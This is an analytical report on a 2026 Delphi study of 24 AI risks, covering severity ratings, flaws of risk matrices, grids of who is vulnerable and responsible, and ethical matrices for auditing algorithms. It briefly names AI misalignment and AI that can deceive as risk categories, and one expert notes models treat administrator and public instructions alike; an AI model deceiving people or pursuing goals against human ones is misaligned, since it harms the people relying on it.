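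Saeri and colleagues accept that the anchors may be unequal, and suggest that a lasting global dictatorship might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. After testing the scale on six experts, who thought aloud as they used it, they raised the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already do more than $10 billion of damage a year. This change left a loss of $50 billion without a level. They argue that any single scale for 24 kinds of risk will be somewhat imprecise, and that agreeing on a better one would take a separate Delphi study. This is reasonable, but "catastrophic" still covers outcomes that few people would consider equally bad.

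The scale is also ambiguous about whether to add up losses over time. One expert, commenting on false information, compared worldwide losses from scams with "the catastrophic $20B level". The scale has no such level, but $20 billion a year for five years comes to $100 billion, so this expert was probably adding up the losses over the whole period. If losses are counted this way, ordinary fraud can count as a catastrophe without any single disastrous event.

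Another expert asked whether to count all the harm that AI does or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. Their example was a formula for kidney function that works less well for some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. If the likely alternative is a blood test that the same patients can't afford, the formula may not be responsible for all the resulting deaths. Two experts who expect the same future could give quite different ratings if they answered this question differently.

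### The five most severe risks

Mean severity is the sum of each level's number multiplied by its probability. The expert on discrimination who chose 70 and 30 points gave a mean of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3. Saeri and colleagues then averaged across experts. These risks came out highest under business as usual:

| Risk | Experts in the area | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophe (95% interval) |
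|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (AI that can deceive, design weapons or attack computers, for example) | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics (races between developers or states) | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False information (which AI spreads inadvertently) | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

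Dangerous capabilities and false information have almost identical means, but the probability of catastrophe is well over one and a half times as high for dangerous capabilities. Experts on false information must have put more of their points on the middle levels. If the ranking used the probability of catastrophe, false information would drop out of the top five, because the probability was about 17% for AI misalignment (AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones) and about 14% for governance failure.

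Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. Pragmatic mitigations lowered the mean severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 of a level. With these mitigations, five risks still had a probability of catastrophe above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralisation (11%). No risk fell below 5%.

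Which side of 10% a risk falls on shouldn't carry much weight, because the intervals in the table are 9 to 13 points wide. Misalignment, at 9%, missed the list of five by about two points. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, and warn that small changes to the anchors could push a risk across it.

The paper is less cautious when it discusses policy. It argues that many risk-governance frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable", and cites guidelines from two US agencies responsible for dams. The team's web summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, changes "many" to "most established" frameworks. Comparing the panel's figures with a safety limit makes sense only if they are fair estimates of how often such catastrophes would happen, and the paper describes them as summaries of belief rather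 than calibrated frequencies. The figures are still a good reason to investigate further, since even a tenth of these probabilities would be alarming.

### How risk matrices misrank risks

With a conventional risk matrix, each expert would have given each risk one likelihood level and one severity level. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%.

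One reason is range compression, where very different risks get the same rating. Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel give an example in a paper on the oil and gas industry, which the petroleum magazine JPT summarised in *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014). On a matrix whose top category starts at $20 million, a loss just over that amount gets the same score as a loss of $50 billion, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout. The Delphi scale has the same problem, since level 4 covers everything from 100 deaths to 1 million.

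A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and a matrix divides each into equal thirds. A data leak with a likelihood of 0.35 and a severity of 0.70 rates medium on likelihood and high on severity. A billing error with 0.65 on both rates medium on both. If the ratings are scored from 1 to 3 and multiplied, the leak gets 6 and the billing error gets 4. But the billing error has the higher expected harm (likelihood × severity), at 0.4225 compared with 0.245 for the leak.

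Moving the borders between cells can't remove this fault. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post on the proofs, explains why. Risks with equal expected harm lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a less likely event has to be more severe to give the same product. The borders of a matrix are horizontal and vertical, so they can never follow such a curve. Near a border, some risks in the lower-rated cell will always be worse than some in the higher-rated one.

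Krisper (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, which uses a US military standard, in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week. Another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating, but a one-ounce spill counts as negligible and a 10-pound spill as marginal or critical. The machine that leaks five times as much therefore gets the lower risk rating.

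The errors are worst when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare harms tend to be severe. For example, every risk on a list might have a likelihood and severity that add up to 0.75, with the borders of a two-by-two matrix at 0.5. A risk with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 is high on one axis and low on the other, so it gets a medium rating, with an expected harm of 0.065. A risk with 0.375 on both axes gets a low rating, although its expected harm is 0.14. Every medium risk on this list has a lower expected harm than every low one, so the matrix gets all of those comparisons wrong, which is worse than random guessing.

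Many AI risks plausibly follow this pattern. Wrong decisions about benefits may be common but do limited harm, while a pandemic from an engineered pathogen would be rare but do enormous harm. It is less clear how often this pattern leads to bad decisions in practice. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* found that writers on public health had paid little attention to Cox's warning in the six years after he gave it. In a test with data on infections from tainted blood, the problem occurred, but on a limited scale.

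Cox also worked out which colourings limit the errors. He set three conditions: every risk in the top category must be worse than every risk in the bottom one, a small change must never move a risk straight from bottom to top, and equal risks must get equal ratings at the two extremes. For a three-by-three matrix with equal steps and three colours, only one colouring meets these conditions. Every cell with the lowest likelihood or the lowest severity gets the bottom rating, and only the cell for high likelihood and high severity gets the top one.

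The panel's probabilities of catastrophe for its top five risks all fall in the lowest third of a likelihood scale divided into equal thirds, so all five would have to rate low in a matrix that follows Cox's rules. People who want to compare rare disasters need a likelihood scale with much finer steps near zero, or a method other than a matrix.

Multiplying scores can rank the same two risks differently depending on whether high or low numbers mean worse. In 25 of the 30 papers that Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel reviewed, higher scores meant worse risks, and in the other five, lower scores did. Suppose that, on a five-point scale where 5 is worst, a frequent nuisance scores 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity, and an occasional fault scores 3 and 2. The products are 5 and 6, so the fault ranks as worse. If the scale is reversed so that 1 is worst, the nuisance scores 1 and 5, and the fault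 scores 3 and 4. The products are then 5 and 12, and because lower is now worse, the nuisance ranks as worse.

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published study in which matrices improved decisions about risk, according to JPT. Defenders of matrices often say they make risks easier to discuss. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested comprehension in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, using two online experiments with 2,699 people. Matrices didn't always convey risk better than plain text. When the underlying scale rose in unequal steps, matrices worked better if their labels did too. These results support better labels, but understanding a matrix doesn't help much if its ranking is wrong.

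The critics mostly want people to stop using matrices. *The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), a master's thesis on the same industry, concludes that the faults are built into the structure of matrices and recommends formal decision analysis instead. Krisper prefers asking experts for a plausible range for each quantity, simulating many possible outcomes, and comparing the resulting losses with what an organisation can tolerate.

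### What spreading the points repairs

The Delphi study partly matches Krisper's method, because its experts gave probabilities for all five levels instead of choosing one. Two invented risks show what this adds. Risk A is certain to reach level 4 and kill 10,000 people. Risk B has a 40% chance of reaching level 5 and killing 1 million people, and a 60% chance of reaching level 2 and killing no one.

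| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 100 on level 4 | 40 on level 5, 60 on level 2 |
| Mean severity | 4.0 | 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2 |
| Expected deaths | 10,000 | 0.4 × 1,000,000 = 400,000 |

A ranks first by mean severity, although B would kill 40 times as many people on average. Taking the mean gives the step from level 4 to level 5 the same weight as any other step, but here it represents a hundredfold increase in deaths. Readers with the full distribution can see the 40% chance of catastrophe and rank the risks differently.

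If level 5 means 1 million deaths and level 4 means 10,000, the same calculation applied to the panel's results gives 215,000 expected deaths from catastrophes alone for dangerous capabilities and 128,000 for false information. Even if the experts who rated false information had put all their other points on level 4, that would add fewer than 9,000. On these assumptions, false information would cause roughly 60% as many expected deaths as dangerous capabilities, although their mean severities differ by little more than 1%. The comparison is rough, because many of the catastrophes the experts had in mind may have been financial or political, with few deaths.

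Distributions also preserve uncertainty. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* points out that when someone has to choose a single category, the ranking can't show whether they were nearly sure or torn between several. In the Delphi study, an expert who expects either very little harm or a disaster can divide the points between those two levels. Because each probability is tied to a level of harm, nobody has to multiply separate likelihood and severity scores, which goes badly wrong when frequent harms are mild.

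But range compression remains within each level. Level 5 starts at just over 1 million deaths and includes human extinction, so it spans a factor of about 8,000. If one expert gives a 10% chance to an accident that kills just over 1 million people and another gives a 10% chance to the death of all 8 billion, both put 10 points on level 5, even though the expected deaths are about 100,000 and 800 million. The results therefore don't show which risk is most likely to cause extinction.

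As in the 2025 survey, averages can hide disagreement. The average would be 21.5% if every expert gave that figure, but also if 80% of them gave 2% and the rest gave 99.5%. Saeri and colleagues report that the panel disagreed most about how many points to put on catastrophe, and they have published their data, so readers can look up the spread. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive page about the results, describes its default figure as the percentage of experts who "chose Catastrophic". A visitor might reasonably conclude that a fifth of the panel predicted a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, but the figure is an average of probabilities.

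### Severity and "top concerns"

Saeri and colleagues also asked everyone on the panel to pick up to three risks that concerned them most, whether or not they had expertise in those risks. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). Competitive dynamics and false information were among the five most severe risks but not the five most common concerns.

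The gap is especially wide for overreliance and unsafe use, which ranked 8th by concern and 20th by severity. This risk includes emotional dependence on AI systems and unsafe trust in them, for instance in a medical emergency. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may pick risks outside their expertise because those risks are prominent, or that experts care about harms that the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

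The scale gives some support to the second explanation. Its ten areas of harm include privacy, property and democratic norms, but none covers loneliness, emotional dependence or weaker social ties. An expert who expected AI companions to leave millions of people lonelier would have had trouble rating that harm on the scale, but could still have named it as a top concern. A regulator who used only the severity ranking would probably give overreliance too little attention. The list of concerns can't replace the ranking, though, because someone can be equally concerned about a likely nuisance and an unlikely disaster.

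AI welfare is a clearer case of a risk that doesn't fit the scale. No area of harm covers harm to AI systems, so Saeri and colleagues asked experts to adapt the human rights column. Several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. The team left this risk out of its main charts and warns readers not to treat the low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant.

### Overlapping risks

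Some of the risks the panel rated overlap. The category for weapons and cyberattacks covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm, while dangerous capabilities covers the abilities themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system helping someone to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. They describe the list in one place as designed to be mutually exclusive and in another as not. They kept the list because dividing the risks more finely would have made an already long survey unmanageable.

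Overlap between risks matters most when people have a limited number of choices. Between 22% and 44% of the panel picked disinformation, loss of a shared reality, or both, depending on how many people chose both. If the list had combined the two as "damage to public information", that might have been the most common concern by a wide margin, ahead of weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

Readers also can't add the probabilities together, because the risks overlap. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they were all routes to the same catastrophe, the chance would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the combined chance, and they caution against inferring a high combined chance from the separate ratings, because the outcomes are probably correlated.

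### Specialists and forecasters

Someone is well calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about one time in five. Weather forecasters can check this every day, but nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists over forecasters with good records because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that most forecasters lack. They concede that their panel may be less well calibrated as a result, and cite research in which specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than successful forecasters did.

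The way people joined the panel could push its estimates up further. The team invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Most of the other panellists presumably came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than those who ignore it, and that letting them rate the risks they know best may also have raised the estimates. The team recruited through several channels for variety, but 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

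Specialists don't always err on the side of alarm. The biosecurity experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, for example, expected AI to match a top team of virologists later than it did. So it would be a mistake to scale down every specialist's estimate by a fixed amount.

The panel's estimates are far higher than those from forecasting tournaments, which put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. But one of the tournaments set its threshold at about 800 million deaths, compared with 1 million in the Delphi study. An estimate of 21.5% for the lower threshold and one of 0.35% for the higher could both be right if about one in 60 catastrophes that reached the lower threshold also reached the higher one.

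Saeri and colleagues also argue that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. That is a loose standard, since estimates of 2% and 20% would meet it and a government might respond to them very differently. They cite a question from the forecasting site Metaculus about AI causing 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. A thousand deaths is only level 4 on the panel's scale, so the question isn't a close match either.

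A better test of the panel's estimates will be possible in late 2030. The panel gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other six at least 5%, so the expected number reaching level 5 is at least 2.1, or about 1.5 with pragmatic mitigations. Correlation between the risks doesn't change these totals, but it makes it more likely that all of them reach level 5 or that none does. If none has by late 2030, the panel was probably too pessimistic. Judging the outcome would first require agreement on whether five years of ordinary scam losses count as a catastrophe.

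### What the ranking leaves out

The panel rated how severe each risk is, but was not asked how tractable it is or which mitigations would work. Saeri and colleagues list this as a limitation and note that decision-makers may prefer to address a moderate risk that is easy to fix.

The comparison between the two scenarios offers a hint about tractability:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of the probability removed |
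|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | About 60% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | About 45% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | About 45% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | About 40% |

The risks that started highest fell the most in percentage points, and Saeri and colleagues give three possible reasons. Experts may think these risks are more tractable, mitigations may already be under way, or a high probability may have more room to fall. Measuring each fall as a share of the starting probability partly accounts for the third reason, and on that measure competitive dynamics improves most.

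Even so, racing between AI developers may not be the most tractable of the four. Saeri and colleagues explain that racing persists largely because no developer wants to slow down alone. In a scenario where companies and governments all make an effort, much of this difficulty is already gone. The 7% probability may therefore apply to a world in which they have already agreed to cooperate, in which case it can't be used to estimate how much a grant or a new law would help bring that about.

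The scenario also has no budget. The team kept its description short because a specific figure, such as a share of national income, might have anchored the answers even though specialists wouldn't know what it meant in practice. Some experts may have imagined voluntary standards and others strict laws, so nobody can calculate the reduction in risk per unit of cost. Saeri and colleagues propose a separate Delphi study on how effective and tractable particular mitigations are. For a catastrophic risk that no available measure can reduce, they suggest considering other responses, such as restricting deployment, pausing development of the most advanced models, or helping society adapt.

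## The 2026 Delphi study: who is exposed and who should act

The same panel also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor are to each of the 24 risks, how responsible each actor is for addressing them, and how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy are. These ratings cover who will suffer from a risk and who should deal with it, which a severity ranking leaves out. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the results in three grids with 672 cells in all (168 for each of the two actor grids and 336 for the sector grid). Unlike in the power-interest grid, a group can score high here because of what it stands to lose, even if it has no power and has never heard of the AI system.

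### Exposure, sensitivity and three parts of responsibility

Saeri and colleagues based the seven actors on US and Australian government standards:

| Actor | Who it covers |
|---|---|
| General-purpose developer | Makers of foundation models, which others can adapt to many uses |
| Specialised developer | Makers of AI for a particular application or industry |
| Deployer | Organisations that put AI to work internally or in their products |
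| Infrastructure provider | Suppliers of computing power, cloud services or data |
| Governance actor | Bodies that make or enforce laws, standards or guidelines |
| User | Anyone who uses or relies on AI without changing it much |
| Affected stakeholder | Anyone "indirectly affected by AI decisions or outputs" |

Vulnerability combines exposure and sensitivity. Exposure is how much an actor's people, operations and assets interact with AI systems or depend on them. Sensitivity is how much harm the actor would suffer, directly or indirectly, if the hazard occurred.

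Responsibility combines obligation (how far the actor should lead efforts against the risk), capability (whether it has the skills and resources) and causal influence (how far it causes or contributes to the harm).

Experts gave one score from 1 to 5 for vulnerability and one for responsibility, and had to decide for themselves how to combine the parts of each score. Suppose a bank's customers never use its AI system but would lose their savings if someone hacked it. Two experts could agree on every fact and still score the customers' vulnerability differently, because one who averages an exposure of 1 and a sensitivity of 5 gives a 3, while one who uses the higher figure gives a 5.

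The single score for responsibility has a similar drawback. It doesn't separate who could act, who should act and whose action would make the difference, which Saeri and colleagues list as a limitation. A cloud company could stop a dangerous project by cutting off its computers, but may have little obligation to police its customers. A small firm that releases a harmful tool has a clear obligation to fix it, but may lack the skills. Both might score 3, but a regulator would want to give the cloud company a legal duty and the small firm technical help.

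### Vulnerable users and responsible developers

These were the typical median ratings across the 24 risks:

| Actor | Vulnerability | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Affected stakeholders | 4 to 5 | 2 to 3 |
| Users | 4 to 5 | 3 at most |
| General-purpose developers | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 |
| Infrastructure providers | 2 | "Comparatively low" |

Governance actors also had a median responsibility of 4 to 5. Infrastructure providers were more exposed than usual to environmental harm, weapons and cyberattacks, AI security vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. The paper describes users' responsibility inconsistently, as moderate at most in the results section but "moderate to high" across many risks in the discussion.

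One expert said that affected stakeholders lack both the agency and the leverage to reduce the risks, so making them responsible would misplace the blame. Another compared AI developers to social media platforms, arguing that the platform is the best place to intervene even though individuals choose to share false claims.

Saeri and colleagues call the gap between those exposed and those responsible a form of moral hazard, in which someone takes too little care because others bear the cost. The gap alone doesn't prove that anything is wrong, though. Airline passengers are most at risk from a badly maintained aircraft, but they shouldn't be responsible for inspecting it. Mandatory standards, enforcement and liability give companies in aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power reasons to protect the public. MIT argues in its web summary that comparable arrangements for AI are new or absent.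 That may well be true, but the panel's ratings don't test it.

Developers also seem to have something to lose, since their median vulnerability is only about one level below the public's. But Saeri and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to liability, damaged reputations and regulatory action, and they consider the legal pressures on developers too weak. One expert thought that companies mostly escape penalties for spreading false information, though places such as the EU might impose bans or large fines. If a government made developers pay for the harm their models do, their vulnerability score should rise and the public's should fall as developers took more care, so a high score for developers could be a good sign.

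The top score on the responsibility scale, 5, is labelled "primarily responsible", but experts could give it to every actor for the same risk. For severity, they had to divide 100 points between levels. So a government can't tell from the high medians for developers and governance actors whether to act first or wait for the companies.

Saeri and colleagues say that when responsibility is shared, each actor can add a layer of defence, but there is a danger that no one will act. They want general-purpose developers and governance actors to keep primary responsibility, and warn that both could fail together, because competitive pressure tempts developers to lobby for weaker rules.

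### When experts count as agreeing

The paper also has more than one rule for consensus. In the methods section, a rating has consensus if at least 90% of experts are within one point of the median and more than 60% choose the median itself. A supplement lowers the second figure to 50%, and the captions on the charts mention only the first condition. Three invented sets of answers, each with a median of 4, show the difference:

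| Chose 1 or 2 | Chose 3 | Chose 4 | Chose 5 | Consensus under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 65% | 15% | All three versions |
| 5% | 20% | 55% | 20% | The supplement and the captions |
| 5% | 30% | 40% | 25% | The captions only |

Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. Experts reached consensus in 81% of the cells with a median of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

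The rule may explain part of the contrast. A cell can have a median of 5 only if more than half of the experts chose 5, so it always meets the supplement's 50% condition. A cell with a median of 3 can fail it even if everyone chose 2, 3 or 4. If the percentages instead use the captions' version of the rule, the contrast is more impressive, because three of the five possible answers are within one point of 3 but only two are within one point of 5.

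Under any version, a 3 in the vulnerability grid usually means that experts disagreed, so a regulator should look at the spread of answers before concluding that the danger is moderate.

### Following one risk across its row

MIT's *Delphi findings*, which presents the results as interactive charts, explains that reading across a row shows which actors a risk affects most, and reading down a column shows one actor's exposure to all the risks. It describes longer bars in one chart as "stronger expert agreement", but in the paper's version of that chart, bar length shows the median rating, so a cell can have a long bar without consensus.

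The row for AI security vulnerabilities covers flaws that attackers can exploit in AI systems, software tools and hardware. The panel included 103 experts in this area. Some of its cells are:

| Actor or sector | Rating |
|---|---|
| Users | Highly vulnerable (4) |
| Infrastructure providers | More vulnerable than their usual 2 |
| Finance and insurance | High vulnerability |
| Model developers | Primarily responsible (5) |

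The ratings for users and developers come from written comments by two experts who disagreed with the panel's results during the study, so the final medians may differ slightly.

Suppose a bank has bought a customer-service chatbot. Its security manager might conclude from this row that banks are at risk and that the company behind the model should fix the problem. One of the two experts disagreed about who should fix it. In their view, the weakness lies in the whole AI system rather than the model, so the deployer, here the bank, has to manage it. They added that it is hard to hold even ordinary software companies responsible for flaws in their products.

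Another expert traced the weakness to models processing instructions the same way whether they come from an administrator or a member of the public. Only external safeguards can help, and these sometimes fail. If the expert is right, the developer has more causal influence over the flaw, while the bank may have more capability to limit the damage, a difference that a single score for each can't show.

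The rating for users is also open to dispute. The second expert accepted that users suffer when an attack succeeds, but argued that it is developers and deployers who are exposed to it. The bank's manager can reasonably start from this row when deciding whom to protect and whom to question, but not when deciding what the bank can leave to others. A privacy expert listed some things a deployer controls: the choice of supplier and contract terms, how long to keep records of conversations, which personal details to remove, and who has access.

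### The most exposed sectors

Information, national security and finance ranked as the most vulnerable sectors overall. The risks behind their high ratings differ, as do those for health care:

| Sector | Risks with high vulnerability ratings |
|---|---|
| Information (publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing) | Disinformation and influence; loss of privacy |
| National security (the armed forces) | Dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks |
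| Finance and insurance | Fraud and scams; AI security vulnerabilities; AI system failures |
| Health care and social assistance | Loss of privacy; discrimination; overreliance and unsafe use |

Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, told MIT Sloan that leaders in the top three sectors shouldn't think of their exposure as generic. Medians were lower, at 2 to 3, in accommodation and food services, in agriculture and manufacturing, and in arts and entertainment.

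It isn't always clear who in a sector is vulnerable. Health care has a median vulnerability rating of 4 for discrimination, but a biased diagnostic tool mainly harms patients rather than hospitals. A cyberattack on the armed forces, by contrast, harms the organisation itself. A health minister who wants to protect patients and an insurer that covers hospitals would need separate ratings.

A sector that ranks low overall can still face a high risk of one particular kind. One expert was surprised that more of the panel didn't consider arts and recreation at very high risk from toxic content, and mentioned sexual chatbots and evidence of erotic conversations with minors. Another rated real estate's risk from false information far higher than the panel did, because large sums pass through a fragmented industry in which fraudsters have already sold houses they didn't own. These are individual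 opinions, but they give people in low-ranked sectors a good reason to read their sector's whole column.

### Judging on behalf of the public

Nobody joined the panel to represent the public. Of the 227 members who gave their type of employer, 156 worked for universities or other research organisations, 12 for governments and 9 for frontier AI companies. Some may have lost a job or a loan because of an algorithm, but they qualified through their work on AI risk. An expert may know better than a benefit claimant how often screening software makes mistakes, but sensitivity also depends on what it is like to go six weeks without money, which the claimant will know better.

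The experts didn't always agree on how far to see the public as victims. One doubted that affected stakeholders are extremely vulnerable to false information from AI, because they already get so much false information from television and other sources that a little more changes less than people think. Another, commenting on toxic content, complained that colleagues treated users as "clueless victims" and said that most of this content comes from users who push the AI to produce it.

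The categories also combine people in different positions. A hospital that relies on a diagnostic tool and a teenager who confides in a chatbot are both users. MIT's *Affected Stakeholder* page lists both advocacy groups and communities hit by automated decisions as examples. So a claimant whose payments stop is in the same column as the charity that campaigns for her, although the charity has lawyers and much less to lose. A responsibility rating of 2 to 3 may be too high for her and too low for the charity.

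One expert wanted an extra category for the recipients of AI-assisted services. They considered a bank highly vulnerable to bias in its AI, but a person refused a loan extremely vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues intended "affected stakeholder" to include members of the public who are subject to AI decisions, but the definition that experts saw mentioned only those "indirectly" affected. A refused loan affects the applicant directly, so experts who read the definition literally may have rated bystanders rather than people like the applicant.

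Every actor in the study was a human role or institution, so animals and AI systems had no column. Experts rating responsibility for AI welfare disagreed about whether the harm was to AI systems or to people. The team acknowledges that the study probably undercounts risks to animals.

### Disagreements about facts and about morals

Saeri and colleagues distinguish disagreements about vulnerability, which they consider largely factual, from disagreements about responsibility, which they consider largely moral. Better evidence could in principle show who is exposed to a risk, but not whether infrastructure providers should be responsible for harm that arises when many AI systems interact. That depends on how much weight people give to distant causes and who they think should be legally liable.

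The distinction helps decide what to do about a cell without consensus. A funder can pay for a study of how often benefit software wrongly flags claimants. But legislatures and courts should decide who compensates those claimants, and AI experts have no special authority on that question.

But the line is less clear than Saeri and colleagues suggest, because capability and causal influence are mostly matters of fact. One expert thought the panel overestimated what developers of general-purpose models can technically do to prevent the loss of a shared reality, and wanted deployers to take more responsibility, for example by limiting access for vulnerable people. Another compared a general-purpose model to a knife, which its maker can't make safe without making it useless, and argued that nobody can trace a discriminatory output to a particular choice in training. Research could help show whether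 these experts are right about the technology.

Judging vulnerability also involves values, because anyone who compares a citizen's lost job with a company's lost reputation has to decide how much each matters. Separate scores for the parts of vulnerability and responsibility would have shown more clearly where the experts disagreed about facts.

### A finer map of roles

Infrastructure providers show how a broad category can mislead. Saeri and colleagues accept that suppliers of data and suppliers of computing power differ in responsibility and vulnerability. One expert added that cloud platforms control which models are available and the price of bias checks. Many specialised developers switch on the platform's bias detection and trust it. Another expert saw no way to hold infrastructure providers responsible for discrimination without giving up privacy.

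Following the supply chain of a single AI system separates these roles. In this invented example, a bank refuses someone a loan:

| Participant | Part in the decision | Actor in the Delphi study |
|---|---|---|
| Data broker | Sells loan records that underrepresent some groups | Infrastructure provider |
| Data-centre owner | Rents out computers without seeing the records | Infrastructure provider |
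| Cloud platform | Hosts the model and sells an optional bias check | Infrastructure provider |
| Model company | Trains the general-purpose model | General-purpose developer |
| Scoring firm | Adapts the model to rate borrowers | Specialised developer |
| Bank | Chooses the system and sets the minimum score | Deployer |
| Loan officer | Follows the score | User |
| Applicant | Loses the loan | Affected stakeholder |
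| Consumer charity | Takes up the applicant's complaint | Affected stakeholder |

A low responsibility rating makes sense for the data-centre owner, but not for the broker whose records helped make the score unfair. The platform's responsibility falls between theirs, since it could include the bias check at no extra cost.

One company can also have several roles. An expert pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic both develop and deploy general-purpose models, and suspected that colleagues were blaming these companies as developers for things they could better prevent as deployers. A law that covered only how developers train models would not cover controls on who may use the finished product.

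Adding roles gives the experts more to rate. With seven actors, 24 risks and two scales, a full set of ratings has 336 cells. Splitting infrastructure providers into three and affected stakeholders into two would raise that to 480, in a survey that Saeri and colleagues already considered demanding. A regulator looking into unfair lending needs only the rows on discrimination and unequal performance, so it could map every participant for those risks.

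## Tables that set stakeholders against concerns

The Delphi panel judged what the public could lose, but it had no members representing the public. An ethical matrix is a table with a row for each affected group and a column for each thing that matters to them, so it shows both who is at risk and how their problems rank. Ben Mepham, of the University of Nottingham's Centre for Applied Bioethics, introduced it in 1994 to judge new food and farming technologies. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who audits algorithms, and Hanna Gunn later adapted it for AI.

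### Mepham's matrix for food technology

The columns of the standard version are three principles. Wellbeing stands for the utilitarian aim of doing the most good, autonomy for the duty to treat others as ends in themselves, and fairness for justice. Mepham, Kaiser and colleagues (2006), in *Ethical Matrix Manual*, give this example for bovine somatotrophin, a hormone that makes cows produce more milk:

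| | Wellbeing | Autonomy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dairy farmers | Satisfactory income and working conditions | Freedom to manage the farm | Fair trade laws and practices |
| Consumers | Safe, acceptable food; quality of life | Democratic, informed choice | Affordable food |
| Dairy cows | Animal welfare | Freedom to behave naturally | Intrinsic value |
| Wildlife and plants | Conservation | Biodiversity | Sustainability |

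Each cell describes what a group would have if the technology respected the principle in that column. A group gets a row if it matters morally for its own sake and the technology affects it differently from the others. Cows therefore have a row, although they would have no power on a power-interest grid and had no column in the Delphi study. Four rows are usually enough, but a version for the Norwegian fishing industry has seven, including one for future generations.

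Users normally compare the present situation with the one they expect after the technology arrives, and many score each cell from –2 to +2. A genetically modified crop might get +1 for farmers' profits and –1 for biodiversity. The scores depend partly on evidence, and the manual's instructions include recording doubts about it, for example if the only data on a crop come from the company that sells it. But no data can settle whether a higher yield justifies threatening the livelihoods of organic farmers. Two people can agree on every score and still disagree about the crop, because any of the three principles may override another in a particular case.

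### The version for algorithms

O'Neil and Gunn published their adaptation in a chapter of the 2020 book *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Symons (2025), in *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the chapter as mainly an argument for a tool to help data scientists and ethicists understand how people design AI. O'Neil's auditing firm, ORCAA, now uses the matrix.

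Mepham's columns were principles fixed in advance. The main change is that ORCAA asks representatives of each group how the system could fail or succeed for them and uses their answers as columns. *Dealing with High Impact AI* (O'Neil, 2023) divides the work into three steps: specify the use case, ask stakeholders for their concerns, then measure the concerns and decide which are most urgent. The use case comes first because the same chatbot could harm different people as a tax adviser than as a homework helper.

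Anyone the algorithm affects can have a row, including the people who build it. A group whose members have different concerns gets several rows. In Dataiku's *Algorithmic Stakeholders*, O'Neil gives the example of hiring software, where older candidates, veterans and candidates with disabilities each need their own row.

The auditors then colour the cells. They consider how likely a harm is, how many people it would affect and how badly, and whether a law forbids it. Red means that a stakeholder could suffer serious harm or that the algorithm breaks a hard rule. Yellow marks a lesser worry, and green means that the system meets the stakeholder's aims. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* illustrates this with software that blocks suspicious payments. A false alarm is a major problem for a customer whose account it freezes, but only a moderate one for the payments company.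 A missed fraud harms the company, while honest customers are indifferent to it.

Auditors use the coloured table to decide what to monitor. *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of slides on the California State Assembly's website, ends the process with statistical tests and a list of tasks for each key risk. O'Neil compares the result to a cockpit, with a dial for each major failure and a red line that the needle mustn't cross.

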